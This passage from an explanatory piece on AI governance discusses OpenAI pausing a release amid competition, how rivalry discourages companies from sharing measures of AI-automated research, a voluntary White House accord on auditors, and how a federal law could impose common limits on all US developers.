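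OpenAI paused despite competition. It gave up a planned release while Google and Anthropic were launching new models, and said it would resume the training it had stopped only when it was confident in additional safeguards. A visible failure had given it reasons to stop that a forecast does not, including attention from Congress and the danger of another break-in. A pause of a few weeks also sets a company back much less than an open-ended one.

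Competition also weakens the evidence that triggers depend on. The best early sign of a sudden acceleration is probably how much AI research is being done by AI systems, and only the companies can measure this well. Sarma and colleagues expect each company to hesitate to publish such figures alone, because competitors could use them and regulators might react. They suggest that companies agree on common measures, or that the government arrange for them to share the data securely.

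In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators, and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and external auditors. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The proposals that Amodei, Altman and Brockman published on 30 November went further by asking for limits that would also bind their companies' competitors. This fits their claim that no company can safely slow down alone, but it also requires little of them until Congress passes a law.

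A law could apply the same threshold to every developer in the United States and have someone who does not sell the model do the measuring. It would not bind developers in other countries, so the argument about rivals would reappear between governments. Congress could also repeal the law under pressure, but it would have to vote on it publicly, whereas Anthropic needed nobody's permission to change its policy.
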